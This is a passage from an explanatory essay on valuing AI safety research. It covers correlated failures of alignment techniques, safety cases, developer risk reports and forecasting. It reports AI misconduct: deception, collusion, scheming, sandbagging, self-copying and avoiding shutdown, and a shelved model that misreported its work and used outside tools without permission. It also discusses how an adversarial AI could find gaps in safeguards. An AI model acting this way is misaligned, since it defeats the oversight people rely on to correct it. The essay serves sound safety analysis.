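α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

where m is the number of components in the group. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is about 1.07%, so roughly one failure event in a hundred disables both pumps. That may sound negligible. But suppose each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure). In a million attempts, both pumps would fail together about once if they were independent. With an α₂ of 1.07%, they would fail together from a shared cause about 21 times.

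The chance that both pumps fail also depends on the cause. It rises to about 3.5% when the cause is something in their environment, such as debris or extreme heat, and is 1.9% for human errors, such as bad maintenance. A second pump of a different make might protect against a manufacturing fault, but it won't help much if the same flood reaches both.

Common-cause failures in American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that there may soon be too few to base estimates on. AI developers already lack this data, because there has been no AI catastrophe in which to count how many safeguards failed together. They can record which safeguards failed in smaller incidents, but those failures may have different causes from the ones that would lead to a catastrophe.

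### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Without such data, Dung and Mai tried to work out by argument which alignment techniques would fail together. They first published their analysis in October 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a real chance of failing, and consider seven that could affect many techniques:

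- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", meaning the money or performance that safety costs them.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people using them to check each other.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.
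- **Judging:** evaluating a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Their table compares these with seven techniques. "Unclear" marks the cases they left open.

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
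| RLAIF | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as RLAIF |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
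| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost (capability and collusion unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the results | Cost, generalisation |

Dung and Mai reached each judgement by asking what the technique relies on. RLHF relies on people recognising good answers, so it could fail once they can no longer assess a model's work. It isn't exposed to collusion between AIs because people provide the ratings. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses each generation of AI to supervise the next, so it could fail if one generation is far more capable than the last. Debate is meant to work for models more capable than people, but it may fail if the gap is too large, since gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans. Scientist AI should avoid deception because a system with no goals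 has no reason to deceive, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have a strong incentive to use something else.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap most, with five failure modes in common. They are easy to adopt because they fit into the way developers already train models, and they share these failure modes for much the same reason. According to the table, adding the other two to RLHF would not protect against any of RLHF's weaknesses.

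Dung and Mai recommend prioritising techniques that fail under different conditions, often even over more reliable ones. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising in theory but too expensive for companies in a race, so they suggest publicly funded projects and political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, since each compensates for most of the other's weaknesses, and more work on generalisation, which is a weakness of every technique except Scientist AI.

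The last recommendation supports the funder's third team. If six of the seven techniques depend on models generalising well, research that makes bad generalisation less likely has an effect like halving the 5% condition in the earlier example. But that doesn't show that this team will make progress.

### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They ran no experiments and didn't estimate how likely any of the seven conditions is. If sudden jumps in capability are likely and collusion is rare, the capability column matters much more than the collusion column, but a simple count of failure modes gives them equal weight. Two techniques can also share a failure mode without failing together. For example, one might stop working after a modest jump in capability and the other only after an enormous one.

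The table and the text also disagree in places, and the same inconsistencies appear in both Dung and Mai's preprint and the published version. According to the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting both would give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two and make it look much less promising. The text also counts extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear.

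For representation engineering, the table and the detailed analysis both list generalisation as a failure mode, because training a model against such a tool might teach it to deceive better. But the paper's discussion lists deception as the technique's only weakness. If the table is right, debate and representation engineering are both vulnerable to bad generalisation, so the recommended combination of the two doesn't cover it.

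Foom reported the study as showing that AI companies' safety techniques don't meet the standard of defence in depth, and Dung told the outlet that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. He may well be right, but the study looked only at ways of making a model aligned. It left out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they are so different from alignment techniques. DeepMind's second line of defence, which restricts and monitors a model as if it were untrusted, is one such addition, so a fair test of the companies' plans would have to include it.

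### An adversary that looks for gaps

A commenter on Foom's article objected that correlations between failures don't matter if the AI is an intelligent adversary, because it could cause otherwise unrelated failures at the same time. In Reason's model, the holes in the safeguards line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes them as opening and closing at random, and says the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". But a capable AI with bad aims might look for a moment when the backup safeguards aren't working.

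Suppose three independent safeguards all fail together in 0.1% of situations. An AI that doesn't look for gaps runs into one about once every thousand situations. An AI that tries 1,000 unrelated situations has a 63% chance of finding at least one gap, and an AI that understands the safeguards well enough to pick the right situation may need only one attempt. So a safeguard's failure rate against accidents can be a very poor guide to its performance against an adversary.

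Defenders of layering reply that the AI may not know about every safeguard and can't easily find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit what the AI can do, which makes the others harder for it to defeat. People who protect computer networks also face intelligent adversaries, and they rely on layers because a perfectly secure system is too expensive or impossible to build.

Alarms make a big difference to the arithmetic. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that people notice the attempt and stop the AI for good. If it keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of succeeding is

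s / (s + d)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and none are detected, an AI that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If people catch 5% of attempts and stop the AI the first time they catch it, its chance of ever succeeding is about 2%. If they catch half, it's 0.2%. A monitor that misses most attempts can therefore still be very valuable, provided that people act on its warnings.

The formula assumes that the AI searches blindly and that the alarm doesn't share a weakness with the other safeguards. Neither assumption is safe for a very capable model. Developers also publish a lot about their safeguards, and models may learn from it. Publishing less would make an AI's search harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's argument that the total risk is acceptable.

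The funder can treat such an adversary as another shared condition. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI can get past any combination of ordinary safeguards, adding more of them can't bring the risk below 5%, though it can still reduce the risk from weaker models and from accidents. Someone who puts that chance at 90% will see little point in layering safeguards, however well each one does in tests.

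## Using such interventions in a safety case

A developer with several safeguards in place still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. A safety case is the developer's argument that it is.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the people responsible for high-rise buildings now use them too. A regulator who asks for a safety case sets a goal and leaves the company to argue that it has met the goal, instead of giving it a list of rules.

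A safety case starts from a top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". No single test can settle something that broad, so the developer splits it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The two sub-claims in this example are that the model wouldn't make people who use conventional cyberattacks more dangerous, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. As evidence for the first, the developer might run a trial in which volunteers try to break into a practice network with and without the model's help.

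A defeater is a reason a step in the argument might fail. For example, the model may have held back on purpose during the trial, or the volunteers may have been worse at getting help from it than a determined criminal would be. The developer has to look for defeaters and then answer each one, change the system so that it no longer applies, or admit that it remains.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument for AI systems.

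| Argument | What the developer claims | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | It hid its abilities in tests |
| Control | It could, but the safeguards would stop it | It can find a gap in the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it won't try | It behaves well only in what looks like a test |
| Deference | AI advisers with a good record judge it safe | The advisers are mistaken or dishonest |

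Inability is the simplest of these to argue, but the argument stops working as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody can argue that such a model is unable to do serious damage, so the safety case has to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour. Most techniques for improving those reduce the risk without eliminating it.

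### From "better" to "good enough"

Suppose a technique cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the technique saves 50 million lives in expectation, which gives any funder a strong reason to support it. But if the developer has promised to keep the risk below 0.1%, the risk is still fifty times the limit. Getting from 10% to under 0.1% would take seven such halvings.

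Another technique might cut the risk from 0.15% to 0.08%. That saves only 700,000 lives in expectation, about a seventieth as many, but it brings the system under the limit. The limit gives the developer a clear rule about when to release, but it is a poor guide to a technique's value, because a fall from 0.11% to 0.09% saves as many lives as a fall from 0.21% to 0.19%.

Any particular limit also needs to be justified. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested in January 2025 that a total existential risk of about 0.25% might be roughly acceptable by ordinary moral standards, though he had some sympathy for 1%. He was weighing that risk against the harm of delaying advanced AI. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would probably want a much lower limit.

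British safety regulation also requires a company to keep reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The safety case therefore has to weigh cost against risk reduction, as a funder does. At the price of saving a life with malaria nets, removing a basis point of risk is worth about $450 million. If the training method does remove one for $29 million, a developer can hardly argue that using it is impracticable.

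Feakins and colleagues also offer ALARP as a way to avoid a problem with existential risk. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the severity is infinite, then even a negligible chance of catastrophe is an infinite risk. ALARP doesn't solve this, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. The developer still has to put a finite value on the harm or use a fixed limit.

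### Where an imperfect technique fits

A technique that only lowers risk can't establish the top claim of a safety case alone, but it can support one of the claims underneath. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues describe this as an implicit argument for risk reduction, because scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining scheming is residual risk, and somebody has to take responsibility for accepting it.

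Those percentages are rates of covert behaviour in tests. To use them in a safety case, the developer also needs to argue that the model behaves similarly outside tests, which is harder to defend because the model can recognise tests. Still, a tenfold reduction is good evidence for a modest claim about how training changed the model's behaviour.

A technique can also remove a defeater. Suppose a developer reports that the model behaved well in 10,000 trials, and a critic replies that it probably recognised them as tests. If the funder's interpretability team can build a tool that detects when the model recognises a test, the developer can answer the critic. The tool makes the existing evidence more informative, so people can make a better decision about releasing the model, even though the tool doesn't improve its behaviour.

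The value of either contribution depends on the rest of the argument. Suppose a case needs three independent claims, and the developer is 95% confident in two of them and 60% confident in the third. Overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 54%. Research that raises confidence in the weak claim to 80% brings the total to 72%, while raising confidence in one of the strong claims to 99% brings it only to 56%. The funder should therefore ask a developer which claim it finds hardest to defend, and check whether any of her three teams is working on that claim.

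### How confidence adds up

A safety case that depends on several claims can be much less certain than any one of them. If a developer is 95% confident in each of five independent claims, and the case needs all five, the probability that they all hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

If we don't assume the five claims are independent, the probability that all of them hold is between 75% and 95%. It is 75% if no two claims can fail together, because the five 5% chances of failure then add up to 25%. It is 95% if the claims can only fail together, as when they all depend on the same assumption. Shared weaknesses make layered safeguards worse, but they help here because the argument needs every claim to hold, and overlapping failures leave fewer separate ways for it to fail.

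Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in part of the cyber argument template above. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking that an argument is logically sound, searching for defeaters and combining the developer's confidence in each part. The fragment had seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. With a hundred components, they would need 99.95% confidence in each.

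They think such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about future events. But their fragment was a chain of independent claims, and a different structure might support more confidence. If a claim has two independent arguments behind it and each has a 90% chance of being enough, there is only a 1% chance that neither is. A developer can also make a more modest claim. They might be confident that the chance of a cyberattack costing more than a stated amount is below 1%, even though nobody can be very confident that a model poses no cyber risk.

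To produce the confidence figures, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing the group's reasoning, and used language models as the experts. Other people can repeat this exercise, unlike a developer's private hunch. But the estimates can still be wrong, and AI judges often share each other's mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible numbers. They recommend the exercise mainly because it improves the case by showing the developer which doubts are most likely to be right, most damaging and easiest to resolve.

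### When the argument itself is wrong

Being 95% confident in a safety case doesn't imply a 5% chance of catastrophe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. One of their examples was the argument that a particle accelerator couldn't destroy the Earth. Their formula is

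P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and in that case the risk is 5%. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the risk the developer calculated. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would hardly change. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

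Halving the 5% would do the same. A technique that shifts the odds can therefore also help in this way, even if the developer leaves it out of the argument. For example, a crude monitor that has nothing in common with the other safeguards may add little to a case that already looks strong, but it lowers the risk when the case is mistaken.

The table shows how confident a developer must be to meet a 0.1% limit, if the risk is negligible when the argument is sound.

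| Risk if the argument is flawed | Minimum confidence in the argument | Minimum confidence in each of seven independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 99.93% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

If a flawed safety argument would leave a 50% risk of harm, a technique that cut that risk to 5% would let the developer tolerate ten times as much doubt about the argument. But the developer still has to estimate that risk for a situation they have misunderstood.

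### Can anyone make a strong enough case?

Greenblatt gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases in time if AI that outperforms top human experts at intellectual work arrives within four years. By "high-assurance" he meant a total existential risk of around 0.25%.

He saw two main obstacles. The company would need to protect the model from the best hackers in the world's most capable governments, since a thief wouldn't have to keep any of the company's safeguards. It would also need to rule out scheming. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence would look favourable, and even then he might put the chance of scheming at about 3%. Getting from there to 0.25% requires a further twelvefold reduction, perhaps by showing that the company could contain a scheming model. He guessed there was a 40% chance that containment couldn't feasibly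 provide even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive.

Greenblatt's argument is compatible with thinking that things will probably go well. Someone can believe there is an 80% chance that scheming won't be a problem and still have no way to tell whether it is one.

He expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case. He didn't want a relatively responsible company to stop on its own, because it could use its models to reduce the risks from less careful competitors. A test designed only to certify safety has little value if nobody would act on a bad result, so he preferred research that helps developers choose between techniques or produces evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. This gives the funder a reason to pay for a fair comparison of several training methods before paying for another test that could only fill a gap in a safety case.

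Some evidence since then suggests that companies do act on bad results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to follow because it said its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company was stopping altogether. A temporary pause also falls far short of showing that the risk is below 0.25%, so Greenblatt's main prediction stands.

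Other critics worry that a safety case will give false assurance. The people who write one usually want to release the system, and they may keep looking for arguments until they have enough to justify releasing it. The British military's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". AI companies have more to gain from a quick release than the people who assessed the Nimrod did.

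Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that alignment researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Safety engineers develop a case from a system's first design to its retirement, whereas alignment researchers mostly argue at release that their tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers designed it carefully, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for placing evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks without arguing why that evidence is enough.

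If they are right, this undermines the main reason for using safety cases in AI. Advocates of safety cases cite the record of nuclear power and aviation, but that record is little evidence that a procedure will work if it omits what those industries actually do.

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that developers don't design the inside of a language model the way an engineer designs an engine. They choose the data and the rewards, then find out what training has produced, so they have to rely more on testing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer. But developers still make choices during training, such as how to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, and they can record which hazards they considered and why they chose one remedy over another.

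Barrett and colleagues offer the same practice as their answer to the worry about false assurance. They call a document that rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and they think Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning applies to documents like that. A record that developers keep from the start gives critics more to examine. Barrett and colleagues would also bring in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. Both measures should make a bad argument easier to catch, but they won't reduce a 3% chance of scheming to 0.25%, and a developer who needs a number that low may not have the evidence for it.

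### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes the nearest thing to a full safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and calls that risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's activities as a whole. It rates sabotage by AI models and the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research as "very low", and novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings aren't numbers, so nobody can compare them with a 0.1% limit. The sabotage rating is also almost the same as in the pilot report, which covered older models, and readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or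 halved in between.

Anthropic assesses each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the danger from everyone else's. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Judging by marginal risk alone can make almost any release look acceptable. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one more may add very little, and every company can use the same excuse.

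The February report concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because it keeps the company in a position to do other useful things. Unlike a fixed limit, this test allows more risk when the benefits are larger. It is also easier to skew in the company's favor, because the company estimates the benefits of its own existence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misalignment as eight claims.

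| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that appears everywhere is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
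| 6 | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough ways for a catastrophe to happen |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered is low |

The first claim supports several of the others. Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to undermine oversight on purpose, such as planning without leaving any sign of it. A reader's guide to the report, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, points out that many of the later claims treat the absence of visible misalignment as evidence that the model isn't misaligned. That reasoning works only if a misaligned model would probably have shown visible signs of it.

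How much passing an alignment assessment should reassure a developer depends on how often the assessment catches misaligned models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned and then passes. If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, passing lowers that chance to 1.1%. If it catches only 20%, passing lowers the chance to 8.2%. The funder's interpretability tool could raise a developer's detection rate from 20% towards 90%, which is probably the best argument for funding it.

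The reader's guide finds the seventh and eighth claims unsatisfying. For the seventh, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and the guide sums up the defence of the list as "we tried our best". Any developer would have trouble doing better, since nobody can list dangers they haven't thought of. But a possible gap in the list is the sort of flaw that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula allows for, and a reason to value safeguards that don't depend on the list.

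Anthropic itself also names several defeaters: models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise more tests than it believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. Confidence in a safety case should fall when something goes wrong, and according to the guide, Anthropic did become less confident in part of the third claim after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

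Outside reviewers have had uneven access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted sabotage report and other materials. It found the evidence clearly represented on the whole, though it wanted more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Under these conditions, even an honest review can check the reasoning much better than the facts.

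### OpenAI's guidelines and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that apply well before release. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is closer to the lifelong approach that Feakins and colleagues recommend, although OpenAI doubts it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

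A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. One team writes the case, covering how it trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Someone outside that team then looks for holes in the case and assesses the risk independently in a dissent report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

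The dissent report directly addresses the fear of motivated argument. But its writer and the people with the veto all work for the company, so outsiders are important too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November, in which METR, Apollo Research and two other groups evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the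 company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain's explanation suggests that the threshold for this decision was at least partly a comparison with the previous model. Comparing two models is much easier than estimating absolute risk, but it can mislead, because the previous model may itself have been unsafe and a more capable model that misbehaves at the same rate can do more damage.

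Thresholds also complicate the funder's estimate of what her grant would achieve. If her training method had been ready in time and had fixed both problems, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The method would have made the model safer, but it would also have led to the release of a more capable model, so it could have raised or lowered overall risk.

The same thing can happen with a numerical limit. A developer might always release the most capable model it can while keeping the risk just under 0.1%. A technique that halves the risk of any given model would let this developer release a model whose risk would otherwise have been nearly 0.2%. The public would get a better product at the same risk as before. ALARP would require the developer to keep reducing the risk below the limit, but no law requires AI companies to follow it.

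So the funder can't assume that halving a model's risk halves the danger to the public. She can count the full reduction for developers that would have released the same model without the technique. For a developer that would have waited, she needs to know what it would have done in the meantime and how much more capable a model it will release with the technique.

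## Whether claims about shifted odds can be tested

The funder has priced the training method and corrected the price for noise, harm and how developers might respond. But nobody has checked any of her numbers against an actual catastrophe. Some critics think nobody could, which would make it pointless to compare projects by how much they shift the odds.

### The case against

An AI catastrophe happens once or never, and neither outcome would show that the training method did nothing. If developers adopt the method and no catastrophe follows, the team can say that the method helped. If a catastrophe does follow, the team can say that it would have been even more likely without the method.

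There is also no control group, because there is only one Earth. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, contrast AI safety with environmental work, where funders can measure water quality, wildlife or carbon emissions. AI safety funders have to use indirect indicators, and which ones they trust depends on how they already believe a catastrophe would happen.

There is no agreed basis for the baseline risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is past frequencies, which insurers use, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is theory, which astronomers can use to estimate the risk of rare large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will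 develop. The third is personal judgement, which produces what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from today's technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the baseline has a clear meaning. Astronomers can work out the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them. But companies make AI systems controllable as part of making them useful, so nobody can separate AI development from the work that makes it safer.

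Finally, if we couldn't test whether projects lowered the risk, we couldn't tell which lowered it more, and the money would go to the team with the best story. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* calls what can then go wrong "hidden failure". It treats a project's impact as its adoption multiplied by its effectiveness. Adoption is fairly easy to check, but a team can work on the wrong problem, or on a solution that doesn't solve it, without anyone noticing. A business that makes something useless soon runs out of customers, but an interpretability team could have users, citations and funding for years without making a catastrophe any less likely.

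### Scoring forecasters

The critics are right that one outcome can't refute a probability. For a single grant, the outcome is hardly evidence at all. Suppose the risk by 2040 is 10% without the training method and a third of a basis point lower with it. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, the odds that the method worked rise by a factor of about 1.00004. (The same outcome says more about the baseline. It would double the odds in favour of someone who had said 1% over someone who had said 50%.)

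People can test a forecaster's record even when they can't test a single forecast. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance and forty of them happen, there is little reason to trust that person's next 10% estimate.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts on the risks and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. When the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. This table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

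| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected slower progress than occurred. They expected too much progress in green technology, where hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost far more than they had predicted. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat members of the public, but the typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot.

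The funder cannot use these results to decide whom to believe about catastrophe, because participants who did well on the short-run questions had no consistent view of the long-run risks. On those questions, specialists did no worse than superforecasters overall, and did better on AI. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because specialists tend to forecast worse. Following that argument would favour low estimates, since the median superforecaster in the tournament put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

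Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different sets of ordinary questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better.

That number depends heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters agree on 99% of those questions, and luck outweighs the difference between them on the rest. Suppose instead that they both answer the same thousand questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between zero and 1%. About five of the events will happen, whereas the cautious forecaster expects ten. This gap is enough to identify the better forecaster more than nine times in ten, so skill with rare events can be measured in principle. The main obstacle is Narayanan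 and Kapoor's other objection, because nobody can list a thousand rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Since 2025 the Institute has also run a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out the method. The Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers found an error in how it had framed a survey question.

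The panel has also mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

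In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares other predictions, including his own as a member of the panel, with what happened. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score, and the actual score in September was 94%. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result yet. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even that summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave this only a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

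Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasting errors are useful to the funder because they came to light within a year or two and mostly went in one direction. If a team says its method will be ready before AI systems become dangerous, she should assume the team has less time than it thinks.

She shouldn't assume that AI will always do better than expected, though. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which some novices could use language models for laboratory work and others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had 77 superforecasters and experts predict the results. The models helped less than most forecasters expected. The median forecaster also predicted that 12% of the internet-only group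 would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did.

### Questions that would change people's minds

If the funder and a sceptic disagree about the baseline, they can at least look for evidence they will both see by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The tournament suggests that discussion alone isn't enough. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

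In 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks looking for such questions. By the end, the median worried participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. According to the Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the answer would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

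McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, were more systematic. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on extinction by AI, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. A question scores well if its answer is expected to change the forecaster's view a lot, so a question about a shocking but nearly impossible event scores badly.

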